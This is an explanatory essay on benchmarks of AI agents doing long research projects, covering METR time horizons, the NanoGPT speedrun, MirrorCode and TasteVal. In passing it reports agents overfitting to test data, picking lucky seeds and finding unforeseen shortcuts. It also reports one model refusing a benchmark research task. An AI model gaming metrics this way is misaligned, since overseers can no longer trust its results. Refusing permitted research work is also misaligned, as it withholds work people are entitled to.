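An agent's score may rise over time because it learns from experience or because more hours give it more chances of a lucky result. *EdgeBench* tested this on 17 tasks by comparing two ways for Opus 4.8 to use the same 12 hours. In a continuous run, the agent kept its files and its record of earlier feedback. In best-of-6, it made six separate two-hour attempts, each starting from nothing. The continuous run averaged 43.0 points and best-of-6 averaged 36.1, so keeping what it had learned gained this agent about seven points.

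The advantage isn't universal. In November, *Infrathon* (2026), a benchmark of work on the software that trains and runs AI models, similarly compared one full-length run with two half-length runs and four quarter-length runs on six tasks. GPT-6 Astra did best with the long run on all six tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 did better with short runs on three. In four cases, the best short run was ahead when its time ended, but the long run later overtook it. On one task, both models' long runs were behind the better half-length run at 12 hours but passed it within the next two hours, so stopping the comparison at 12 hours would have reversed the result.

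Each model had only one long run per task, so luck could account for some of these differences. They may also reflect the trade-off in best-of-k between escaping a dead end and building on earlier gains. The later hours of a run often add little. Across the 25 tasks in *Infrathon*, the median gain in the second half was about 2.4% for Astra and 2.5% for Claude.

### Agents that beat human results

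Outside these benchmarks, agents have beaten people on some fixed metrics in projects that lasted days or weeks. METR (2026) warned in July that the size of such contributions relative to human effort is hard to judge, and that the reporting is biased towards successes. Two well-documented cases show how much the results depend on the conditions of the comparison.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set agents to work on a problem in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. As a stand-in for this, researchers train a strong model using only the answers of a weaker one, which are often wrong, and try to get the strong model to do better than its teacher. The measure is the share of the performance gap recovered:

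PGR = (result − weak teacher) ÷ (ceiling − weak teacher)

The ceiling is the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If the teacher gets 60% right, the ceiling is 80% and a new method reaches 75%, the method's PGR is 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, shared their findings in a forum, and reached 0.97. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports a cost of about $18,000 for the agents' 800 hours of work, or $22 per hour.

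However, the two sides did not compete on equal terms. At eight hours a day, the researchers would have put in about 112 hours. They were also tuning known methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could submit their predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge in effect turned the test data into validation data. Some agents trained many copies of a model with different random seeds and kept the one that happened to score best. People also helped the agents by giving each one a different direction to explore. Without this, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas and progressed more slowly.

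A fairer test applies the methods to data that the agents had not been optimising for. Clark (2026) reported in the April newsletter *Import AI 454* that the best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human baseline. A second method also worked on mathematics but failed on coding.

The other case is the NanoGPT speedrun. In one version of this competition, participants try to reach a given prediction error in as few training steps as possible, rather than in the shortest time. They can't change the model or the data, but they can change the optimizer, which is the rule for adjusting the model's weights, and related settings such as the learning rate. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents carried out about 10,000 training runs over two weeks. The better one, running Claude Opus 4.7, needed 2,930 steps,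 compared with the human record of 2,990.

The agents had help from people here too. Prime Intellect intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes to enforce the rules or move an agent on from a method. More importantly, the agents could read human competitors' submissions, and they combined and tuned the ideas in them. In a separate phase, Prime Intellect allowed only new ideas, and neither agent improved on the baseline.

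For Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August, 18 models worked without internet access in 153 runs, some of which lasted more than a week. They started from a method that needed 3,290 steps. By then, a human competitor had submitted a record of 2,600, and no agent matched it. The best, Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726 and so closed 82% of the gap. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* gives each model's record after one day and at the end of its best run:

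| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Steps at the end | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 3,100 | 3,058 | 3.4 days |

Half of Fable 5's progress came after the first day, so a 24-hour limit would have missed it. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro led Kimi K3 by 25 steps after a day but finished 128 steps behind, in runs of similar length. The early lead is weak evidence of a real difference, since two runs of the same model in the same harness can be 54 steps apart at that point. The later gap is less likely to be due to chance, although it also comes from one run per model. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs and continued only the most promising after 24 hours, so these week-long results reflect some best-of-k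 selection.

None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. This may reflect the competition as much as the agents, because human competitors haven't relied much on invention either. In April, METR (2026) analysed the records in the original, timed version, where people had made training 31 times as fast. Ideas imported from elsewhere accounted for a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas for 3.0, and newly invented ones for only 1.6.

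### The fixed metric

More time doesn't change what counts as success in these tasks. Even with nine days for the sparse-attention task, an agent would still be rewarded for the flawed pattern if the verifier measured only average prediction error. Kirgis and colleagues make a related point about verifiable tasks, which they say include PostTrainBench, the weak-to-strong project and the speedrun. They argue that raising a score can't teach an agent which hypotheses are worth considering or what evidence would settle a question.

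The tasks do leave room for smaller hypotheses, and some agents tested them well. In one speedrun attempt, Kimi K3 suspected that a step in the optimizer was too imprecise. It built a small numerical simulation, found settings that made the step much more precise, and tried them in training. The resulting model was slightly worse, so the agent dropped the idea that more precision was better. This was real research, but the agent could stop there only because it needed a lower error rather than an explanation.

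A method that wins on a fixed metric may also fail to solve the problem the metric stands for. Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system. The improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. The method depended on the untrained model having clear preferences between answers, and those preferences were weak on the new data. The researchers suspect that a better way of eliciting the preferences would have helped. But in August, Anthropic reported that agents in a follow-up project had found training methods that reduced problems such as deception better than experienced researchers' ideas did. It also reported that the best method still worked on a model 4.5 times as large.

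Wen and colleagues conclude that the main constraint on alignment research is shifting from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations, because somebody has to find metrics that agents can improve without overfitting. In their own project, people did this work, and it was hard. For example, they balanced correct and incorrect answers at every difficulty level in the coding data so that a model couldn't guess the label from how hard a question looked. The agents still found shortcuts that the researchers had not predicted.

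## Measuring task length by the time people need

A score of 0.68 in AutoLab, 51.3 points in EdgeBench and 2,726 steps in the speedrun have no common unit, so they can't show whether agents now manage longer projects than they did a year ago. METR's time horizon measures the length of a task by the hours a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time.

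METR's chart of time horizons against release dates has influenced people well outside the field. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) credit it with helping to build support for slowing down AI development. They and several other writers have also found flaws in it.

### From human times to a horizon

METR first collects tasks. For the original study, Kwa and colleagues took tasks from RE-Bench and a larger set called HCAST, and added 66 short new ones. Most involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. The shortest take a person seconds and the longest about 30 hours. Each has clear instructions and a program that scores the result.

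METR then pays skilled people to do the tasks as quickly as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. Typically about four people attempt each task. METR excludes failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, calculated by multiplying all n times together and taking the nth root. This gives one very slow person less effect on the result than an ordinary average would. If three people succeed in 2, 4 and 8 hours, the geometric mean is 4 hours, whereas the ordinary average is 4.7.

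Next, each AI model attempts every task several times, usually six to eight, and each run counts as a pass or a fail. The time the agent takes plays no part in the calculation. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which is an S-shaped curve that gives the probability of success for any human time:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time people need for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. A computer searches for the values of h and β that best match the recorded passes and fails. When t equals h, the exponent is 0 and the formula gives one half.

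Suppose a model has a horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. Each time the task doubles in length, the odds of success are multiplied by e^−0.6, or about 0.55. The odds are 1 to 1 at 8 hours, 0.55 to 1 at 16 hours and 0.30 to 1 at 32 hours. The probability of success at 32 hours is therefore 0.30 ÷ 1.30, or about 23%.

| Time people need | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 86% |
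| 4 hours | 65% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 35% |
| 32 hours | 23% |

The same curve gives an 80% horizon of about 1.6 hours in this example. A company that needs work to be right four times out of five can expect that from this model only on tasks much shorter than eight hours.

METR (2026) groups similar tasks into about 80 families of 1 to 20 tasks each. To keep large families from dominating the result, METR divides each task's weight in the fit by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 20 counts as much as about 4.5 unrelated tasks.

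### What the number refers to

An eight-hour horizon refers to the time people need for a task. METR rejects the common reading that it means an agent can work alone for eight hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look up less information.

At the task length where a model succeeds 50% of the time overall, its success rate can still vary widely from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

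METR also doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier repairs can understand.

METR times people who have as little context as a new hire, so someone who already knew the codebase might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner, as METR's own maintainers did.

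### The series since March 2025

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, at around 50 minutes. They found that the longest horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster in 2024. By the end of 2025, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours and 50 minutes, a figure Rein discussed on AXRP.

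Models were failing fewer and fewer of the tasks, so METR (2026) released version 1.1 in January 2026. It raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. When METR combined the new estimates with the old ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the long-run doubling time was still 196 days. For models released since 2023, it was only about 131 days. This is why some accounts of the chart give a doubling time of seven months and others four.

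Within weeks, METR (2026) described the larger collection as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models passed most of it. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

METR estimates such intervals by bootstrapping. It resamples the existing tasks at random, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, refits the curve, and repeats this many times to see how much the horizon moves. When a model fails often, its failures make it clear where the curve passes 50%. But Opus 4.6 failed mainly on the few longest tasks, so a sample that left some of these out could raise the estimate by tens of hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

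METR published its next update on November 20 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new collection includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and some that depend on judgment, where models did worse. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the longest horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

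Horizons become 3.3 times as long in a year if they double every seven months, and ten times as long if they double every 3.6 months. At the faster rate, a horizon of 12 hours in February would have grown to about 46 hours by September, when GPT-6 Astra came out. This is close to a work week, but it only weakly confirms the trend, because the two figures come from different collections of tasks and the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is already longer than a work week.

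Forecasts from the start of the year show how fast the estimates moved. In January, Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026 and gave only a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. By early March, Cotra thought this prediction was much too conservative.

### Tasks that nobody has finished

Timing people becomes impractical as tasks get longer. If a task takes a person 200 hours, four attempts take 800 hours. At a hypothetical $100 an hour, timing this one task would cost $80,000, and some of the people may give up before finishing.

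Even in version 1.1, METR lacked valid human times for some tasks, sometimes because too few people had succeeded. Nguyen and Fithian note that experts set the recorded times for 29% of the 228 tasks. Some of these times come from the test runs that METR uses to check that a task works, and others are estimates. Cotra points out that the longest tasks are more likely to have estimated times. According to Faisal, most of the human times in the November collection are estimates.

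Estimating means judging how long a skilled person would take without watching anyone finish. An engineer might divide a program into parts, compare each with something of known length, and add time for debugging. Such estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two. If the errors go in both directions, they partly cancel out over many tasks, although they still make the curve less precise. If experts consistently estimate long tasks at twice their true length, the longest horizons are also roughly doubled, which at the current pace equals 3.6 months of apparent progress.

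Item response theory, a statistical method that designers of school exams use, measures how hard a question is from people's answers, not from how long it takes. If only the best students get a question right, it is hard, whether it takes one minute or twenty. In the same way, a task that only the strongest AI models solve is harder for AI than one that nearly all of them solve.

This method can place an unfinished task on a scale of difficulty, but that scale isn't in hours. Estimating how long the task would take a person requires comparing it with tasks of similar difficulty that people have completed. Few such tasks are a week long, so METR has to rely on experts' judgment for tasks of that length.

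### MirrorCode

Coding tasks can be much longer and still be scored automatically. In April, *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) announced a benchmark that METR had funded and built with Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI. In each task, an agent has to rebuild an existing program without human help or access to the program's source code. The 25 programs range from small Unix utilities to interpreters and cryptography tools, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the hardest would take an engineer weeks to months without AI assistance.

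One of the programs is gotree, a toolkit for biologists with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. By that estimate, and assuming a 40-hour work week, the agent was about 6 to 49 times as fast as an engineer.

These tasks are easy to check because a working original exists. Given the same input, the new program must produce exactly the same output as the old one, and Epoch AI withholds some of the tests so that an agent can't pass by storing the expected answers. A computer can compare two outputs in moments, even if the code would take weeks to write. The original also defines correct behavior, so the new program has to reproduce even its mistakes.

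Agents also need a large enough budget to attempt such work. According to The Decoder, many coding benchmarks limit spending to between $1 and $10 per task, even for tasks that would take a person weeks. A single run on one of MirrorCode's largest tasks cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days. Opus 4.7 ranked first in early results with 56%, though stronger models have come out since, and every model tested failed on the most complex programs. The main leaderboard covers the 15 medium and large programs, and agents must write each one in two programming languages, usually Go and Ada.

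The most serious reason to doubt these results is that the original programs are public. A model may have read gotree's code during training, and reproducing it from memory would take much less skill than working it out. Epoch AI therefore screened the programs for signs of memorization. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did, which suggests that memorization doesn't fully explain their success, though it may still have helped.

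The range of 2 to 17 weeks also shows how imprecisely an estimate can place a task on the time horizon scale. Seventeen weeks is 8.5 times as long as two, or about three doublings. Horizons double every 3.6 months, so the uncertainty about this one task equals about 11 months of progress.

The gotree task is long partly because the program has many parts of moderate difficulty. Its commands presumably share some code, so forty people could not simply write one each. But a mistake in one command need not spoil the other 39, and an agent can find and repair it later. A 17-week research project may contain fewer pieces of work, each depending on the conclusions of the one before.

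### Errors in the human times

METR leaves failed attempts out of the human times in the earlier collections. METR (2026) explains that people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task, but some presumably failed because the task was hard. If two people finish in four hours and a third gives up after twelve, a recorded time of four hours understates how long the task takes a typical person, and a model that solves it gets too little credit.

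*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons with the failed attempts included, which raised them by 28–47%. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times, including those based on few or no attempts, widened the confidence intervals by 14%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

The doubling time is stable because it depends on the ratios between models' horizons. If three successive models have horizons of 1, 2 and 4 hours, and a correction raises each by 40%, the new horizons are 1.4, 2.8 and 5.6 hours, which still double from one model to the next. A correction of 28–47% equals only one to two months of progress at the current pace.

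The errors could be larger, because people differ a lot in how fast they work. If every human time were wrong in the same direction by the typical size of those differences, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. A 12-hour horizon could then be 5 hours or 28. METR also concedes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the people it timed. Using their times would shorten every model's horizon.

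Errors in the human times distort the doubling time if they grow with task length, but not if they are constant. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR's harder tasks attracted stronger people. If they did, the recorded times for long tasks are too short compared with those for short tasks, and true progress has been faster than the chart suggests. Consistently overestimating the times for the longest tasks would instead make progress look faster than it was. Such overestimates matter more now that most of the human times in the collection are estimates.

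### Is a doubling always the same size?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the 228 tasks and 26 AI models of version 1.1. They replaced the straight line relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve fitted to the data.

The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person half an hour is barely harder for AI than one that takes two minutes, despite being about four doublings longer. Outside this range, the curve is close to a straight line. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, yet both increases have the same height on METR's chart because both are tenfold.

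The correction matters most for models from the time of GPT-4, which had a horizon of about 4 minutes. The estimates changed substantially for six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. In March, METR had thought it relatively unlikely that letting a task's difficulty for AI differ from the time people need would have such a large effect. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

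Nguyen and Fithian also compared how well each method predicted results on tasks not used to fit it. They divided the task families into five groups and tested the curves on each group after fitting them to the other four. Their estimates did better than the baseline on all 12 accuracy measures, and much of the improvement came from the mid-strength models. For most individual models, however, the gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

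METR's horizons are also a good measure of model ability. Nguyen and Fithian calculated each model's ability using item response theory, without converting it into human time, and put the results on the same scale as METR's. The two sets of values were almost identical (R² = 0.996), so a reader who distrusts the hour estimates can still use METR's chart to see how AI ability on these tasks has grown.

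This defense works for the tasks in version 1.1, the longest of which take about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising in a straight line beyond that point, and it could level off again. Suppose month-long programs like those in MirrorCode are only slightly harder for agents than week-long ones, because they mainly contain more commands. A small improvement in ability would then raise the horizon from a week to a month, which would appear on the chart as a large jump.

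### Reading the trend into the future

Even if the time horizon of every model so far had been measured perfectly, forecasters would still have to choose a curve to extend. In 2025, METR compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic trends and found that the exponential fitted much better than the other two. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable trends to the data from version 1.1 and got very different forecasts, even though all four fitted the existing data about equally well.

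Both results can be correct. The record rules out slow, steady growth of a few extra minutes per year, but it is too short and too noisy to show whether the doubling time is shrinking. One year ahead, forecasts based on doubling times of 3.6 and 7 months already differ by a factor of three.

METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons differ greatly between fields. A critic of the chart, replying to readers at the news site Transformer, argued that this adds little support, because many of those benchmarks also rely on guessed human times and unrealistic tasks, and AI companies train their models to do well on them. If the benchmarks share the same errors, their agreement isn't independent evidence. The objection raises some doubt about the estimated hours, but it is harder to apply to the growth itself, since models from 2026 complete tasks that those from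 2024 almost never did.

### Repeated runs and the risk of failure

Running one task eight times provides less information than running eight different tasks once each. If runs were independent and METR's fitted probabilities were right, a model's attempts at a task would all have the same outcome about 60% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian found that all the outcomes matched in 83% of cases. Whether an agent succeeds often depends on the task rather than on luck, so best-of-k would help less with these tasks than the average success rates suggest.

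This pattern also limits what a time horizon can show about long projects. If an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour of work and completes eight-hour tasks half the time, it should complete 32-hour tasks about 6% of the time (0.5^4). The logistic curve in the earlier example gives 23%. The difference could mean that agents become more reliable as they work, perhaps because they learn about the project.

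A mixture of tasks would produce nearly the same figures without any learning. Suppose that on half of the tasks the agent has an 80% chance of getting through any eight hours of work without failing, and on the other half it has a 20% chance. Its average success rate on eight-hour tasks is again 50%. On 32-hour tasks it is (0.8^4 + 0.2^4) ÷ 2, or about 21%, although the agent's risk of failure per hour stays constant during each task.

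*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that horizon curves don't show how the risk of failure changes during a task, and proposes using repeated runs to measure it. In the example, the average success rate on eight-hour tasks is 50%, and two runs of the same task would both succeed 34% of the time. If every task had the same 50% chance of success, that figure would be 25%, so the chance of success must vary between tasks. With enough repeated runs on tasks of several lengths, researchers could separate this variation from real changes in reliability.

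### Long work and slow evidence

Very different kinds of work can take a person the same amount of time. Rebuilding a program may take 40 hours because there is a lot of code to write, while finding out why a model loses track of details in long documents may take just as long because the first three explanations are wrong. An agent with a 40-hour horizon has shown that it can do tasks like those in METR's collection, most of which are much more like rebuilding a program.

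The skills an agent needs depend partly on how long it has to wait for results. When rebuilding a program, it can make a change, run the code and see an error within seconds. It may make hundreds of mistakes and still finish if it keeps track of what it has done and corrects them one by one. That takes planning and persistence, and the growth in time horizons is good evidence that agents have improved at both. But rebuilding a program doesn't require an agent to choose well when the next result is days away. The longest task in version 1.1 took people only about 30 hours, so no task could include a wait like the nine-day training run in the sparse-attention project.

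METR's tasks, like the optimisation tasks, have a fixed measure of success, so the scoring also leaves out ambiguous evidence. In follow-up work, METR found that agents performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Naam (2026) likewise argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons in AI companies' own work are far shorter than METR's chart implies.

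Longer tasks alone won't close this gap, because even month-long tasks could give an agent feedback every few seconds. A more informative test would compare tasks that take people equally long but differ in how quickly they return results. If a model passed half of the eight-hour tasks with immediate feedback but only a fifth of those where each result took a day, its eight-hour horizon would hold only for the first group.

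## Delayed feedback

An agent can correct its course only when a result comes back, so the wait for results limits how many corrections fit into a project. An eight-hour task with a score every ten minutes has time for 48 successive corrections. A six-week project with three-day training runs lasts 126 times as long but has time for only 14.

Each decision therefore has to be better. If 30% of an agent's ideas work, it finishes the short task with about 14 improvements. It would need every idea to work to make as many improvements in the project.

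These figures leave out the time it takes to decide on a change and write the code. With that included, the number of rounds is:

rounds = total time ÷ (time to prepare a run + time to wait for the result)

In the short task, a person who needs 50 minutes to prepare each change completes 8 rounds, while an agent that needs five minutes completes 32. In the six-week project, a person who spends eight hours on each change completes 12 rounds, while an agent that spends half an hour completes 13. The agent prepares changes 16 times as fast but completes only one more round, so tests with quick scores overstate the value of fast coding in research with slow feedback.

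### Parallel runs and pilots

Running experiments in parallel makes up for part of the delay in feedback. Suppose a researcher wants to find the highest learning rate at which a model still trains properly. From each run, she learns only whether the rate she tried was too high, so a well-chosen run halves the range of possible answers. Fourteen runs in sequence narrow the range to 1/16,384 of its original width. Starting all 14 at once uses the same amount of computation but narrows the range only to 1/15.

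Three runs at a time are a reasonable compromise. Each round then narrows the range to a quarter of its size, so seven rounds give the same precision as 14 single runs. She finishes in half the time but uses 50% more computation.

But she can only run experiments in parallel if she knows what to try. In the sparse-attention project, more machines would not have helped her study individual layers earlier, because she got the idea from the nine-day run.

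A pilot, a small version of an experiment that uses little compute, shortens the wait for feedback. Suppose one idea in five would help at full scale, and a forty-minute pilot correctly predicts whether an idea will help 80% of the time. Out of 100 ideas, 16 of the 20 good ones and 16 of the 80 bad ones pass. Half of the ideas that pass are good, so testing 14 of them at full scale yields about seven improvements, compared with about three from 14 runs without pilots. Finding 14 ideas that pass takes about 44 pilots, or 29 hours on one machine.

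This calculation treats a wrong pilot as bad luck, but a pilot can also be wrong because small models behave differently from large ones. In the following hypothetical example, method A starts out better, but method B gains more from each increase in size:

| Model size | Error with A | Error with B |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| 10 times larger | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 100 times larger | 0.81 | 0.78 |

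Repeating the smallest pilot with new random seeds would only make the researcher more confident in the wrong method. A second pilot at ten times the size would show B catching up, if the differences between seeds are small enough for her to see it. Without that evidence, she would probably reject B early and never find out it was better.

Pilots can also make a method look better than it is, as happened in the sparse-attention project and with the method Wen and colleagues tried on Claude Sonnet 4.

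Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, raises the more general possibility that much AI progress depends on algorithms that emerge only at new scales of training. Pilot runs at existing scales would then miss some of the best ideas, however well an agent chose its experiments. Davidson leaves the question open, but counts METR's recent claim that AI research faces no foreseeable bottlenecks as evidence against this possibility.

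### Confounded feedback

When a result does arrive, the feedback may be confounded, meaning that several causes could have produced the same number. For example, a sparse-attention model might finish three days of training with an error 4% higher than expected. The idea may be bad because its attention pattern leaves out words that the model needs. But the code may also be selecting the wrong words, part of the training data may be missing, or the run may have resumed with the wrong settings after a machine failed.

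If only one of these four explanations is true, finding it can take three repeat runs, since ruling out three explanations leaves the fourth. Those runs take nine days, more than a fifth of the six weeks. With ten-minute runs, the same search takes half an hour.

A careful researcher avoids some of these reruns by checking the parts beforehand. If she sets the sparse pattern to include every earlier word, the model should give practically the same output as with full attention. The check takes seconds, and a mismatch means the code has a bug, whether or not the idea is good. She also changes one thing at a time. If a new pattern raises accuracy by three points and a new data filter lowers it by two, a run with both shows a gain of one point, and she may keep the filter.

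*Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (April 2026) treats delayed and confounded feedback as a central difficulty for agents. By the time a result arrives, an agent may no longer have access to its earlier reasoning, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. In systems with several agents, agents often pass each other short summaries that leave out the detail needed to explain a failure.

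The team's harness, AiScientist, keeps this detail in shared files. A coordinating agent uses short summaries and an index of the files to decide what the project needs next, then calls on specialist agents to analyse the paper, rank the tasks, write the code or run the experiments. These specialists read the files relevant to their job and record what they did. The logs of coding decisions and experiments are append-only, so no agent can erase an earlier failure. An agent investigating a poor result can look up what the coding agent assumed and what earlier runs showed.

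The team tested this design with an ablation, removing the shared files to see how much they contribute. AiScientist's PaperBench score with the model GLM-5 fell from 33.7 to 27.3. A simpler agent using the same model scored 22.6, so the files account for more than half of AiScientist's advantage over it.

The effect was larger on MLE-bench Lite, a set of 22 Kaggle competitions, where the medal rate fell from 82% to 50%. Almost all the loss was in silver and gold medals, and the agents still produced valid submissions about as often as before. The files apparently mattered mainly for improving a solution after a first version worked.

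The ablation is good evidence that agents need a reliable record of their own work, but it doesn't show how they cope with long waits. In one 23-hour run on a competition to detect insulting comments, AiScientist completed 74 rounds of experiments, about one every 19 minutes. Both benchmarks also stopped each attempt after 24 hours, so no agent had to wait days for a result.

### Choosing the next experiment

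If a project allows only 14 rounds, its outcome depends heavily on which experiments the agent runs. Ordinary benchmarks don't separate skill at choosing experiments from skill at coding, because a good idea implemented with a bug scores badly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separated the two by giving every participant the same programmer.

The benchmark has eight tasks in AI research, such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models. The model under test acts as the Researcher. It describes an experiment in words, and a second agent, the Coder, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8. Each attempt may use up to 40 hours of computation on one H100 and 120 hours of wall-clock time.

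Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two attempted each task, with the same Coder and the same budgets as the models. The experts spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading up on the field beforehand, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best expert attempt on each task became the baseline.

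The main measure is a compute multiplier:

multiplier = expert's GPU hours ÷ model's GPU hours, to reach the same score

The comparison uses the final score of whichever side did worse. If the expert finishes lower after 40 hours and the model reached the expert's final score after 20, the multiplier is 2. If the model finishes lower after 40 hours and the expert reached the model's final score after 10, the multiplier is 0.25.

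Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mainly because multipliers vary so much between tasks. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but excluding that task entirely barely changes the result. The comparison is demanding because the baseline uses the best expert on each task, while the model's figure averages six runs per task.

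The fixed Coder doesn't seem to have held the models back. Opus 4.8's multiplier was 0.80 when it did both jobs itself and 0.84 when it worked through the Coder.

Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores relative to the experts have doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period. Recent models have reduced the computation they need to match an expert much more than they have improved their final scores with the full budget.

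If Opus 5.5's advantage carried over to the six-week project, it could do in 14 rounds what would take an expert about 32 (confidence interval 16 to 61).

TasteVal is weak evidence that the advantage would carry over, though, because its feedback is fast. Scoring a submission typically takes under ten minutes, on top of the experiment itself. In an example task that Jaffe and Sherburn published but did not use in the benchmark, the Researcher chooses 500 million tokens, or pieces of words, from about five billion. A 33.5-million-parameter model then trains on them, which should take minutes on an H100, so dozens of rounds would fit into the budget. The budget does make experiments scarce, as they are in slow research, but a bad choice wastes much less than three days.

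### Using the wait

An agent can use a long wait to think. Jaffe and Sherburn tried a harness that kept Opus 5.0 reasoning during each experiment until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. The agent often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing the results and listed conditions for stopping an experiment early. It was 1.38 times as efficient as the same model in the normal harness and cost 53% more. The interval for the efficiency ratio is 0.86 to 2.18, so the harness may have made no difference to efficiency.

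An agent that could predict how experiments will turn out would need less feedback, because it could skip some of them. To test this ability, Jaffe and Sherburn gave several models descriptions of 1,173 experiments and the earlier scores from the same run, then asked them to predict the next score. They measured errors on a scale where 1 is the typical change in score from one experiment to the next. Always guessing the previous score gives an average error of 0.61, and random variation in training and scoring makes an average error below about 0.21 impossible. Models have closed about half of this gap. If the trend continues, they will close 90% of it around October 2030.

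Experts were still better at judging whether a result was meaningful. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much scores vary between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, while the experts usually made one change at a time.

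These habits would do more harm in a slow project. Suppose identical runs typically differ by 0.5 points, and an agent builds on a 0.3-point gain that was only luck. If each run takes ten minutes, the agent may lose an hour before the gain fails to reappear, but if each run takes three days, four more experiments based on that gain would take 12 days.

### Work without a clear score

All of these results come from tasks with a precise score. Jaffe and Sherburn modified four tasks so that the Researcher knew a hidden score existed but not how it was calculated, and lost access to the validation data and its scores. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison also understates the models' performance, because the experts could see the score while they worked.

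Both models responded sensibly by building their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that it expected to resemble the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and these tests often predicted the real score poorly. In June, METR (2026) also saw Claude Mythos 5 choose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task, even though it solved some software tasks that no earlier public model tested by METR could.

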